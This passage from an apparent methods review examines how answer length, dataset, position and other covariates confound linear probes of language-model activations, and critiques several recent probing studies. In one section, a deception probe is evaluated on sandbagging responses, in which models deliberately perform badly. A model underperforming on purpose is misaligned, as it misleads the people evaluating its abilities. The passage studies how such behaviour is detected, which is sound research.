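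Partial correlations can also test the opposite explanation, that a score is related to length only because both are related to the target. *The First Token Knows* (2026) does this for a confidence score based on the first token of an answer. On PopQA, a dataset of factual questions, the score had correlations of −0.13 to −0.16 with answer length in three models. Adjusting for whether the answer was correct shrank these to between −0.02 and −0.04, so the score seems to be related to length mainly because wrong answers are longer. On TriviaQA, most of the correlation remained in two of the three models, at −0.17 and −0.18, so length may play a larger role there.

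### Removing length from the activations

Partial correlation adjusts the predictions of a finished probe. Residualization removes length from the activations first and then trains a new probe on what is left. For each dimension $j$ of the activation, the researcher fits a line to the training items and subtracts its prediction:

$$\tilde{x}_{ij} = x_{ij} - (a_j + b_j\,\ell_i).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of answer $i$. After this step, no dimension correlates with length in the training data, so no weighted sum of the dimensions does either.

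The researcher should estimate $a_j$ and $b_j$ on the training folds only and then apply them to the test items. Estimating them on the whole dataset removes each dimension's correlation with length overall, but not within the training and test sets separately. A slight positive correlation in the training set then comes with a slight negative one in the test set, so a probe that learns from the first will be wrong on the second. Derangements push an accurate probe's score below zero in a similar way.

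*Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* compared the two approaches by predicting people's sex from brain scans while removing the effects of brain size and age. Both reduced the model's performance, as expected. Fitting the adjustment within the training folds gave better estimates of how well the model would do on new data.

This kind of residualization removes only linear relationships. If some activations reflect the logarithm or square of the length, a probe may still be able to use them. Adding those terms as covariates helps.

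Unlike residualization, removing a single "length direction" from the activations can leave a lot of length information behind. Suppose an activation consists of the two numbers $\ell + u$ and $u$, where $\ell$ is length and $u$ is unrelated to length but has the same variance. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the length exactly, so a regression that predicts length finds the direction (1, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves only the sum of the two numbers, $\ell + 2u$, which still has a correlation of 0.45 with length. Residualization would leave $u$ in both positions, which contains no length information.

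*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses the single-direction method to study how language models evaluate sources. One of its probes separates plausible claims about methodology from specious ones, which are systematically shorter. After the researchers removed the length direction, the probe still had an average AUC of 0.79 on subject areas it hadn't trained on. Length alone reached 0.81, but within the same subject areas, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The probe probably detects more than length, though some length information may have remained after the removal.

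### Length-only baselines and matching

A length-only baseline predicts the target from answer length instead of activations. In the example above, its correlation with the ratings is 0.6, higher than the probe's 0.55. This comparison is a little unfair to the probe, which has to make its prediction before the answer exists. A fairer baseline would train a separate probe to predict length from the same activations, then use only that predicted length to predict the ratings.

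Adding length to the probe's inputs does not control for it. *Confounds in neuroimaging* explains that this gives the model the information the researcher doesn't want it to use. A researcher can still learn something by comparing the combined model with one that uses only length, as in the increase from 36% to 37.4%.

Matching controls for length, including its nonlinear effects, without having to model them. For each highly rated answer, the researcher finds a poorly rated one of almost the same length, then trains and tests the probe only on these pairs. But many answers have no match and are discarded. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on physical strength, which excludes many of the strongest and weakest people. Discarding data reduces the study's statistical power and narrows the range to which its results apply.

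A looser alternative is to keep all the answers and calculate a separate score for each range of lengths. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for its hallucination detector, which has an AUC between 0.955 and 0.980 in each of four length groups. Length differences between the groups can't explain those scores, but differences within a group could still contribute, especially in the last one, which runs from 174 to 854 characters. The AUC was 0.865 among the longest tenth of outputs, but that estimate comes from only 31 items.

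### Predicting whether code will pass

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports a probe that still predicted correctness after residualization. The probe had an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone, and more flexible models of prompt length did no better than the simple one.

When the study removed the linear effect of prompt length from the activations, the AUC fell only to 0.842, a loss of about a tenth of the probe's advantage over guessing. Prompt length can't explain most of the probe's accuracy, although other properties of the prompt still might. For example, the tasks come from several programming-contest websites, and a probe could do well by recognizing the sites with harder problems.

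An earlier version of the paper also reported a result that did not hold up. When the model's first attempt failed, it received an error message and tried again. The researchers measured how the activation shifted between the two attempts. The average shifts for successful and failed repairs differed by a vector with a norm of 9.76. When the researchers shuffled the success labels 1,000 times, the norm averaged 3.64 and never reached 9.76.

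But the successful repairs had started from shorter programs, averaging 189 tokens compared with 291 for the failed ones. Their prompts had also grown less, and they involved different types of error. After residualization on these covariates, the norm was 3.72 (p = 0.126). The current version of the paper withdraws the analysis because successful repairs were too rare to support it, so the result is not good evidence about how models repair code. It is still a clear example of a large effect that survived a shuffle but that covariates could explain.

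### A perfect score for types of reasoning

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined whether a language model represents three types of reasoning differently. Deduction draws conclusions that must follow from the premises, induction generalizes from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation. They took 250 questions of each type, each from a different dataset:

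| Type | Dataset | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0, logic puzzles | 4 |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge, science questions | 4 |
| Abductive | αNLI, explanations of everyday events | 2 |

A linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out questions. None of 5,000 label shuffles matched that accuracy (p < 0.0002). Sahoo and colleagues then residualized the activations on the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that the separation was "entirely driven by format confounds".

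That conclusion doesn't follow, because the source dataset and the label are the same variable. Every LogiQA question is labeled "deductive", and no other question is. Removing the linear effect of the source subtracts each dataset's average activation, so all three types end up with practically the same average. A logistic probe then can't do better on its training data than by giving every question the same probabilities.

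Removing the source would reduce the probe to guessing whatever the original differences were. Suppose the three datasets contained English, French and German text and the label was the language. The model certainly represents which language it is processing, but the probe would still perform at chance. Sahoo and colleagues list as a limitation that this step may remove real signal. They leave for future work a less drastic test that removes only the option count and response length.

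They also report that a classifier using only the number of answer options gets 33.3% of the types right, which appears to be wrong. Every question with two options is abductive, so the classifier can get all 250 of those right. It can get another 250 right by labelling every four-option question "deductive". Its accuracy should therefore be 500/750, or 66.7%. A classifier that gives every question the same label would score 33.3%, so perhaps the option counts were not passed to the classifier correctly.

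The number of answer options can't be the whole explanation either, because the probe was still almost perfect when Sahoo and colleagues used only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options. The two datasets differ greatly in topic and vocabulary, so a probe on word counts would probably separate them too. That baseline would have been more informative than the residualization.

Their other evidence against separate reasoning types is also weak. They compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and the expected description was the closest match in 42.5% of cases. They call this only slightly above chance, but with 750 questions it is about five standard errors above 33.3%. They also steered the model from one type of reasoning towards another and found no significant advantage over random directions. That test used at most 15 questions, so it could easily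 have missed an effect.

Sahoo and colleagues are still right that the original 100% accuracy is not evidence of separate reasoning types. When each label comes from a single dataset, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of reasoning type from the effect of dataset, so the study needs different data. A better design would use at least two datasets for each of the three reasoning types, training the probe on one dataset of each type and testing it on the others. A single dataset with several types of reasoning in the same format would also work.

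### Template wording and token averaging

Style can affect a probe even when the questions and labels stay the same. A 2026 experiment tested this with a deception probe, using responses collected by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. The probe was trained on 287 role-playing dialogues, some honest and some deceptive, and tested on 912 answers to multiple-choice questions, where the deceptive answers were sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

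The probe used the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over all tokens in each response. Its AUC on the multiple-choice answers was 0.221, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones. With 912 answers, this is about 15 standard deviations below the 0.5 expected from shuffled labels, so the predictions were clearly related to the labels, though in the wrong direction for detecting deception.

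The researcher then replaced each answer with a fixed sentence that stated the same choice, and repeated the test with a second probe that used only the last four tokens of each response:

| Tokens averaged | AUC, original answers | AUC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same change in wording raised one score and lowered the other by about the same amount. The difference between the two changes was 0.400 (95% confidence interval 0.350 to 0.448).

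Averaging activations over all the tokens in a response weights each part by its length. If a response has 90 tokens of explanation and 10 that state the choice, the explanation gets 90% of the weight. Replacing the response with a short sentence removes the explanation. Using only the last four tokens gives much more weight to how the response ends, although their activations can still reflect earlier text.

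However, the fixed sentence changed more than style, because it also removed the reasoning that had made an answer count as deceptive. The answer still kept its original label. In earlier tests on other models, removing only the formatting tags made little difference, so the tags alone are unlikely to explain the reversal. A score based only on which dataset a question came from had an AUC of 0.946, so the source of the questions is another possible shortcut. The opposite changes also appeared within each dataset, but some of the groups were very small.

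In addition to the model, layer and type of probe, readers of a deception study need to know which tokens the researcher averaged and whether honest and deceptive responses had the same format.

### When length is part of the effect

Adjusting for length is a mistake when the property a probe measures causes the length. For example, reasoning models write more when questions are harder. Suppose a probe for difficulty has a correlation of 0.7 with difficulty, and difficulty has a correlation of 0.9 with the number of reasoning tokens. If the probe's errors are unrelated to length, its correlation with length is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Controlling for length then gives a partial correlation with difficulty of only 0.39, even though the probe detects only difficulty.

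Epidemiologists call this overadjustment. *Not always towards the null* describes the standard case, in which an exposure affects an outcome partly through an intermediate variable. Adjusting for that variable blocks the path and biases the estimate of the total effect.

As the paper's title indicates, the bias doesn't always make an effect look smaller. Adjusting for length can even create a correlation where none exists. Suppose answers get longer when a question is difficult and when the user asks for detail, and that difficulty and requests for detail are unrelated. A probe that detects only requests for detail is then uncorrelated with difficulty. But among answers of the same length, those with a request for detail tend to be about easier questions, because the request already accounts for some of the length. If difficulty, requests for detail and random variation contribute equally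 to the variance in length, the partial correlation between the probe and difficulty, controlling for length, is −0.5.

In the ratings example, the correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.55 are compatible with two explanations, so a researcher can't decide from them alone whether to adjust for length. The experts may simply prefer long answers, in which case the partial correlation of 0.15 is more relevant. Or the model may write longer answers when it has more relevant information, and the experts may be rewarding that information. Length is then partly a result of what the probe should detect, and 0.15 is too low.

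Prompt length is fixed before the model does anything, so it can't be a result of the model's own forecast. It may still be a sign of difficulty, so a researcher testing whether a model recognizes hard tasks might not want to control for it. Controlling for it makes sense if the question is whether the model has information beyond what prompt length reveals.

Experiments that change length directly provide better evidence. Sheng and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates easy math problems from hard ones. Subtracting it made the models reason for fewer tokens and generally lowered their accuracy, while adding a moderate amount sometimes improved accuracy. This suggests that longer reasoning helps the model reach the right answer, although the intervention may have affected accuracy in some other way. If longer reasoning does help, removing length from a probe for correctness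 would discard information about part of the process that makes answers correct.

For the ratings example, a researcher could ask the model to answer every question in about 150 words, collect new ratings and activations, and refit the probe. If the correlation stayed near 0.55 when length hardly varied, length could not explain most of it. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because the word limit might also remove real differences in quality. Having experts rate short and long versions of answers with the same content would help show whether they reward length itself.

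## Shuffling only among items of the same position, topic or length

A restricted shuffle accounts for a covariate such as length in the baseline, whereas adjusting for length changes the activations, the predictions or the choice of items. For example, the shuffle might swap ratings only among answers of similar length, so that long answers still get the ratings of other long answers. A probe that detects only length then scores about as well on the shuffled ratings as on the real ones.

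### The procedure

Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, describes the method for medical classifiers. Applied to a probe, it has four steps:

1. Sort the items into groups with the same or a similar value of the covariate.
2. Shuffle the targets within each group, separately for training and test items.
3. Refit the probe on the shuffled training items and score it on the shuffled test items.
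4. Repeat many times.

For a mismatched-target baseline, the researcher keeps the original probe and shuffles only the test targets within groups.

In the four-item example from the section on derangements, the predictions and targets are both −3, −1, 1 and 3. If the first two answers are short and the last two are long, only four orders keep every target within its length group. Their correlations are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, so the floor is their average, 0.8, whereas the average over all 24 orders is 0.

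In general, let $X$ be the prediction, $Y$ the target, $A$ the covariate and $Y^*$ the target after a restricted shuffle. The average covariance over all such shuffles is

$$E[\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y^*)] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,A)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}.$$

This holds because an item is equally likely to get any target in its group, so its expected target is the group's average. Differences within groups cancel out, and only differences between groups remain. The formula is exact when the covariate has two values. With more values, either the average prediction or the average target must also be linear in $A$. The shuffle itself doesn't require linearity, which is an advantage over linear residualization.

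For the expert ratings in the previous section, the floor is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the real correlation is 0.55. Chaibub Neto proves that the gap between the two is the partial covariance. Here the gap is 0.07, and rescaling it gives the partial correlation of 0.15. So a restricted shuffle adds little when the score is a correlation and the relationships are linear. It is more useful for scores such as AUC, which have no simple formula like this, and for probes that the researcher refits.

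Shuffling within covariate groups also gives a valid p-value, because these shuffles form a group in the mathematical sense. The null hypothesis is that activations and targets are unrelated among items in the same covariate group.

### How wide to make the groups

Length is continuous, so the researcher has to divide it into ranges. If the ranges are too wide, answers within a range still differ in length and the floor is too low. Ranges that are too narrow hold few answers, so many answers keep their own ratings after the shuffle. In a range of $g$ answers, each has a 1 in $g$ chance of keeping its own rating, so the floor includes about $1/g$ of the effect that the shuffle should remove.

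The table below applies this to 200 rated answers, assuming normal distributions, linear relationships and groups of equal size:

| Groups | Answers per group | Floor if no answer keeps its own rating | Floor with arbitrary within-group shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

With two groups, the floor omits more than a third of length's contribution. With 100 pairs, the floor includes half of the 0.07 that length doesn't explain. Derangements within groups avoid this second problem, so they work well for reporting a floor when the groups are small. Arbitrary shuffles remain the right choice for a p-value.

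A researcher can keep splitting the groups until the floor stops rising. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018) did this with age in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*. The floor was much too low with two age ranges and still slightly low with three, and it stopped rising at four.

A study can control for several covariates at once by giving each combination of values its own group, but the number of groups grows quickly. Five length ranges, ten topics and four formats make 200 groups. In this example, that leaves one answer per group, so shuffling within groups changes nothing.

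The same happens when the covariate determines the target, as dataset determines reasoning type in Sahoo and colleagues' study. Shuffling within datasets would leave all 750 labels unchanged, so the floor would equal the real accuracy of 100%. That match would show the problem more clearly than the 33.5% they got from residualization.

### Does the floor measure confounding?

In 2018, Chaibub Neto proposed using the floor to measure how much of a classifier's performance comes from a confounder, a variable that creates a misleading association between the features and the target. Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the idea to classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from phone-sensor recordings of people walking. The participants with Parkinson's tended to be older, and age affects how people walk. The classifiers had AUCs above 0.81, but shuffling the diagnoses within six groups defined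 by age and gender gave a floor of about 0.7. They subtracted the floor, rescaled the difference, and estimated an "unconfounded" AUC of about 0.66.

*Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu, 2019) showed that shuffling within groups can make a harmless variable look like a confounder. In its simulated data, the label affected the features but a second variable did not. The shuffled baseline should have stayed at 0.5, but it rose steadily as the second variable became more strongly associated with the label. If positive and negative items are equally common, and 95% of the positives are in one group and 95% of the negatives in the other, shuffling within the groups leaves about 90% of the labels unchanged, so a classifier can still learn the real signal from them.

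The same year, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, proved that the original proposal was biased. Suppose all variables have a variance of 1. The disease $Y$ affects the feature $X$ with strength $d$, while age affects the feature with strength $a$ and the disease with strength $c$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = d + ac, \qquad \text{floor} = ac + dc^2 .$$

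The confounder contributes only $ac$. The extra term $dc^2$ is part of the direct effect, and it is zero only if there is no direct effect or age is unrelated to the disease. With $d = 0.5$, $c = 0.6$ and $a = 0$, age contributes nothing, but the floor is still 0.18. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore advise against using the floor to estimate a confounder's contribution in such problems.

The significance test remains valid after this correction. A probe that clearly beats a restricted shuffle detects something beyond the covariate, provided that the groups are narrow enough. But the floor measures how much the covariate could predict, regardless of the causal relationships. In the previous section's example of a probe that detects only difficulty, length was a result of difficulty. The floor would be 0.63 × 0.9 = 0.57, compared with a real correlation of 0.70, even though length isn't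 a confounder.

### Swapping partners within a topic

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes can distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones about the same subject. The main dataset, Twin-70, has 70 pairs of requests, seven in each of ten categories. Each probe was the direction from the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones, with both averages computed from other data. The pair-ranking score is the share of pairs in which the harmful request gets the higher probe score.

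For the baseline, Schwarz kept the probe scores and shuffled the harmless requests within each category 10,000 times. The table also includes the AUC over all 140 requests. Because this compares every harmful request with every harmless one, it equals the average pair ranking under a shuffle that ignores category.

| Model | True pairs | Shuffled within category | Shuffled freely | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
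| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.829 | 0.712 | 0.701 | 0.0004 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.886 | 0.757 | 0.751 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.929 | 0.855 | 0.812 | 0.0031 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.929 | 0.825 | 0.818 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.929 | 0.880 | 0.860 | 0.0504 |

Both floors are far above 0.5 because every wrong pair still contains one harmful and one harmless request, and the probes partly separate the two. Restricting the shuffle to a category raises the floor by only 0.006 to 0.043, so the broad category explains little of the pair ranking.

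About one request in seven keeps its true partner in these shuffles. Excluding those matches would lower the within-category floor to about 0.69 for Llama and 0.87 for Qwen 2.5 32B.

The test measures whether a harmful request outscores its own harmless partner more reliably than it outscores other harmless requests in the category. Any difference probably arises because partners share a specific subject and similar wording, which shift both scores in the same direction and cancel out in the comparison. The p-value of 0.0504 for Qwen 2.5 32B is therefore not evidence that its probe fails to detect harm.

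Swapping the two labels within each pair would test harm detection more directly because it holds the subject fixed. The chance floor would be exactly 0.5, and Llama's 58 correct pairs out of 70 are about 5.5 standard deviations above it. But a probe that ranks requests well within pairs can still be a poor filter. At the threshold Schwarz had set on the earlier data, Llama's probe blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

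### Position in a chain of reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses a restricted shuffle to rule out one shortcut. The researchers had two models reason through questions from 25 tasks, then copied single activations from the written reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly, and trained a linear probe to predict this label.

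Activations from early in the reasoning are recovering more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The first control, described earlier, gives every position one random label. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate. These are the average AUCs:

| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Real labels shuffled within position |
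|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The first control measures how well the probe can identify position. The second measures how much knowing the position would help predict the real success rates, which vary much less sharply between positions than the random labels do. Knowing the position would help very little. The average selectivity against the second control is 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

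Position is one covariate, but questions also differ in how easy they are to recover. Of Llama's 9,120 questions, 350 have no recovering activation. Shuffling across questions at the same position removes these differences between questions, so a probe that recognizes easy questions would also beat the control. Shuffling among the activations of a single chain of reasoning would hold the question fixed.

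### Step number in an agent's task

In other studies, the covariate accounts for most of the score. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, studied how long a written plan keeps affecting an AI agent. Llama-3.1-70B wrote a plan near the start of household tasks in a text-based game. The researchers then replayed each run without the plan and compared the activations before each action. The average difference (one minus cosine similarity) fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second.

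A ridge probe predicted this difference from the activations of the run with the plan, excluding the first action. On held-out tasks, its $R^2$ was 0.847, compared with 0.575 for a regression on the step number and its square. The activations therefore contain information about the plan's effect that this regression misses. But Mehta and Datta chose the layer using the full dataset, so they call the result exploratory.

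Shuffling among different tasks at the same step would be a stricter baseline than this regression because it preserves the average at every step, while a quadratic curve can only approximate those averages.

They also trained a classifier to distinguish the second action after the plan from the fourth and later ones. Its AUC was 1.000 at layer 8, compared with 0.297 when the labels were shuffled. But the step number determines the label, and a linear regression could predict the step number from the same layer with an $R^2$ of 0.998. Shuffling labels only among items from the same step would leave every label unchanged, so the baseline AUC would also be 1.000. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that the classifier could be learning the step number. They also report a "within-step" AUC of 0.588, but don't explain how they calculated it.

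### What a below-chance floor can indicate

With an AUC of 0.297, the refitted classifier usually ranked positive items below negative ones. Mehta and Datta attribute this to chance variation in cross-validation with a small sample. For $n_p$ positive and $n_n$ negative items, the standard deviation of a shuffled AUC is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_p+n_n+1}{12\,n_p\,n_n}}.$$

With 80 items in each class, the standard deviation is 0.046, so 0.297 would be more than four standard deviations below 0.5. With 17 in each class, it would be only two below. Chance is a plausible explanation only if the sample was very small. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times would show whether the average is also below 0.5.

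If the AUC is below chance, the way the researcher divides the data may be responsible. Suppose the researcher holds out one item at a time from five positive and five negative items. A very strongly regularized probe predicts the share of positives in its training data. That share is 4/9 when the held-out item is positive and 5/9 when it is negative, so every positive item ranks below every negative one and the AUC is 0. Folds with the same mix of labels prevent this, and Mehta and Datta used them for their classifiers.

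Restricted shuffles can cause a similar problem when the groups are small. Suppose a probe is trained on one request from each of Schwarz's pairs and tested on the other. A shuffle within pairs always leaves one request labeled harmful and the other harmless. If the probe's predictions depend on the subject, it gives the test request its partner's label, which is always wrong, so the floor could be close to 0. Schwarz avoids this in cross-validation by keeping both requests of a pair in the same fold.

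A below-chance AUC floor inflates the gap between the real and shuffled scores, just as a negative $R^2$ floor does. Here the gap is 0.703, although a perfect classifier scores only 0.5 above chance. In a milder case from the chain-of-thought study, the probe for Qwen on a causal judgment task had an AUC of 0.524, and the within-position floor was 0.482. The selectivity of 0.042 is positive, as it is for all 50 probes, but nearly half of it comes from the floor being below 0.5.

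### Word categories in a model's weights

*Learning to Read Out* applies the method to weights instead of activations. A language model's unembedding matrix has one row for each token, and the model uses that row to calculate the token's score as the next word. The researchers probed these rows in Pythia-160M for 35 categories of words, such as animals. The median balanced accuracy rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end.

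Words in a category may also have similar frequencies or lengths, and the rows could reflect that instead of meaning. The researchers therefore shuffled the category labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length, row norm, spacing and token type. They also trained probes on random sets of tokens matched on the same properties. The two controls are closely related, since shuffling labels within such groups also selects a random set of matched tokens.

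By step 512 of training, 33 of the 35 categories were above the 95th percentile of both controls, and by step 1,000 all 35 were. A separate probe that used only these properties predicted some categories well early in training, so an ordinary shuffle would have been a weak baseline there. None of the controls keeps variants such as "dog" and "Dog" together. When the researchers put all forms of a word on the same side of the train-test split, the final median fell slightly, to 0.841.

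### How much of each score the floor accounts for

To compare the studies, we can subtract the score for guessing from both the real score and the floor, then divide the second result by the first:

| Study | Covariate | Real score | Floor | Share from floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaibub Neto and colleagues, Parkinson's | Age and gender | 0.81 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Schwarz, Llama 3.1 8B | Category | 0.829 | 0.712 | 64% |
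| Schwarz, Qwen 2.5 32B | Category | 0.929 | 0.880 | 89% |
| Chain of thought, Llama 3.1 8B | Position | 0.836 | 0.552 | 15% |
| Chain of thought, Qwen 2.5 7B | Position | 0.796 | 0.532 | 11% |
| Mehta and Datta, regression | Step number | 0.847 | 0.575 | 68% |

(The last floor comes from the regression on step number. Guessing scores 0 in that row and 0.5 in the others. The Pythia study gives percentiles instead of average floors, so it isn't included.)

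Similar percentages can mean very different things. In the chain-of-thought study, position was a possible shortcut, and the low percentages are good evidence that the probe doesn't depend on it. In the agent study, the 68% is variance that a simple count of steps could predict. Schwarz's 64% and 89% come mostly from the probes' general ability to separate harmful from harmless requests, which is what the study set out to test.

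## Self-reports scored against the wrong concept

Schwarz's restricted shuffle gives each harmful request a different partner from the same category. A mismatched-target baseline can instead leave every item in place and swap the concept. This helps test self-reports, in which a language model rates its own state with a number. Developers have started using such ratings when assessing model welfare, but it is unclear what the numbers measure.

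Suppose a model rates its happiness after each of 200 conversations, and researchers correlate the ratings with scores from two probes, one for happiness and one for interest. If the ratings reflect happiness in particular, they should correlate more strongly with the happiness probe's scores. A cheerful topic that raises the ratings and both probes' scores adds to both correlations, so it doesn't favor the happiness probe.

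### Four states in eight models

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, ran this test on eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They asked each question separately and then removed it from the conversation.

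Their probes are simpler than regression probes. For wellbeing, they told the model to act happy and then sad while answering the same neutral questions, and took the difference between the average activations in the two conditions. They scaled this difference by the variance of each dimension to get a direction. An activation's score is its position along that direction.

They read each probe over the model's last reply, before the rating question, and again at the token where the model starts to answer it. The first two columns of numbers below show how many standard deviations the rating rises when the score of the matching probe rises by one, after adjusting for drift over the conversation. The last two compare the matching probe with the strongest of the other three, ignoring signs:

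| Concept | Matching probe, before question | Matching probe, after question | Matching minus strongest other | Same, with probes shuffled among concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.07 | −0.20 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.19 | −0.11 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.14 |

Over all 32 combinations of model and concept, the matching probe's association with the rating was on average 0.08 lower than that of the strongest other probe. This does not by itself show that the ratings favor the wrong concepts, because comparing the matching probe with the best of three others biases the difference downward. Suppose a rating's associations with the four probes are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If we pick the "matching" probe at random, the difference is 0.2, −0.2, −0.3 or −0.3, which averages −0.15.

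Martorell and Bianchi's shuffled baseline also averages −0.15, so the real figure of −0.08 is slightly better than chance (p = 0.013). But the matching probe came first in only 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with the 8 expected by chance. The difference would be easier to interpret if they subtracted the average of the other three associations instead of the highest, because it would then be zero by chance.

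Weak probes can't easily explain the result. Steering each model by adding a probe's direction to its activations changed the tone of its replies as intended for every concept, according to a separate judge model. The impulsivity probes also separated test texts much better than the interest probes did, yet the impulsivity ratings were less specific.

The ratings weren't very specific to the model either. Martorell and Bianchi asked the same models how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed. A model's self-rating had an association of 0.27 to 0.38 with its rating of the user and 0.31 to 0.44 with its rating of "the assistant".

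### What steering adds

The researchers also steered the models while the models gave their ratings. Pushing the activations along the direction for the rated concept moved the rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. The average difference in ratings between pushing down and pushing up was 2.1 points for wellbeing and about 1 point for each of the other concepts.

For the two smallest Llama models, they compared these effects with those of 20 random directions of the same length. The probe's direction beat all 20 in only four of eight cases. In the 1-billion-parameter model, random directions could move a rating by almost 4 points.

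This is good evidence that some ratings depend on the probed directions, but it doesn't test specificity, because the researchers measured each rating only while steering the model along that rating's own concept direction. Steering along the interest direction might move the wellbeing rating just as much. Measuring each rating under steering along all four directions would give a causal version of the mismatched comparison.

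### Why shuffling the conversations would miss this

In Llama-3.1-8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.10 with the wellbeing probe (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.15) and 0.77 with the interest probe. If we shuffled the ratings among conversations, both associations would fall to about zero. The wellbeing rating would therefore pass the shuffled-pairing test, and a researcher who had only the wellbeing probe would conclude that the rating weakly measures wellbeing.

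The same would happen in many of the other combinations. The association with the matching probe was positive and significant in 19 of the 32, but another concept's probe did better in 10 of those 19. Of the 96 associations between a rating and the wrong probe, 62 were significant. The covariate that a shuffle misses here is another of the model's states.

### When the concepts are correlated

A high score on the wrong concept isn't always a bad sign. Happy replies often sound interested too, so the two probes may give similar scores. Suppose a rating depends only on what the happiness probe measures. Its correlation with the interest probe will then be

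$$r_{\text{interest}} = r_{\text{happiness}} \times \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two probes. If the rating correlates with the happiness probe at 0.50 and $\rho$ is 0.8, we should expect a correlation of 0.40 with the interest probe even though the rating is perfectly specific.

Researchers should therefore report the difference between the matching and mismatched correlations, here 0.10, along with the correlation between the probes. In this example, even a perfectly specific rating could have a difference of at most 0.10, but the same rating would have a difference of 0.50 if the probes were uncorrelated.

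Correlated probes also make the difference easier to measure, because much of the noise affects both correlations equally. With 200 independent conversations, the standard error of the difference in this example is about 0.04. It would be about 0.08 if the probes were uncorrelated with each other but still correlated at 0.50 and 0.40 with the rating.

Another option is to predict the rating from both probes in one regression. In the example, the regression gives the happiness probe a weight of 0.50 and the interest probe a weight of 0. As with answer length, noise can distort this adjustment, here by giving the interest probe a positive weight.

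Correlated concepts explain little of the result in *Don't Ask*. After the question, the typical absolute correlation between two probes was only 0.15. Differences in how strongly the probes correlated explained about 11% of the variance in the mismatched associations. The ratings correlated more strongly than the probes did. For wellbeing and focus, for example, the correlation was 0.42 between the ratings and 0.16 between the probes. One possible reason is that the models tend to give high or low numbers whatever the question.

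### Asking a model to report an arbitrary direction

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested whether a model can report its position along a direction that the prompt never names, whereas the previous study used familiar concepts. They took short first-person sentences describing moral and immoral behavior, measured the model's activation along a chosen direction for each one, and converted each measurement to a label of 0 or 1. They then showed the model a series of labeled sentences and asked it to label a new one.

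One direction came from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as it saw more examples, and it did best on the morality direction. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their full activation space.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offered a simpler explanation. The labels for the morality direction mostly match the morality of the sentences, so a model could learn to sort the sentences by morality without access to its activations. To test this, they randomly permuted the moral and immoral labels before training the probe, which gave an arbitrary direction unrelated to morality.

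The permuted labels only determine the direction, unlike in an ordinary shuffled-pairing baseline. The labels given to the model come from its real activations along that direction, so a model that can read this part of its activations could in principle get every answer right.

Singh and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't give exact figures in the text. With the original labels, accuracy was "considerably above chance". With the permuted labels, it fell to about what a model would get by always choosing the more common label. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

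Li and colleagues could best reply that they never claimed models can report every direction. They found that reports were more accurate for directions that have a clear meaning or explain a lot of variance. A direction fitted to random labels may have neither property, so their account would predict failure on it. They also found that accuracy remained substantial on principal components that had little to do with morality. They say explicitly that their method doesn't reveal abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

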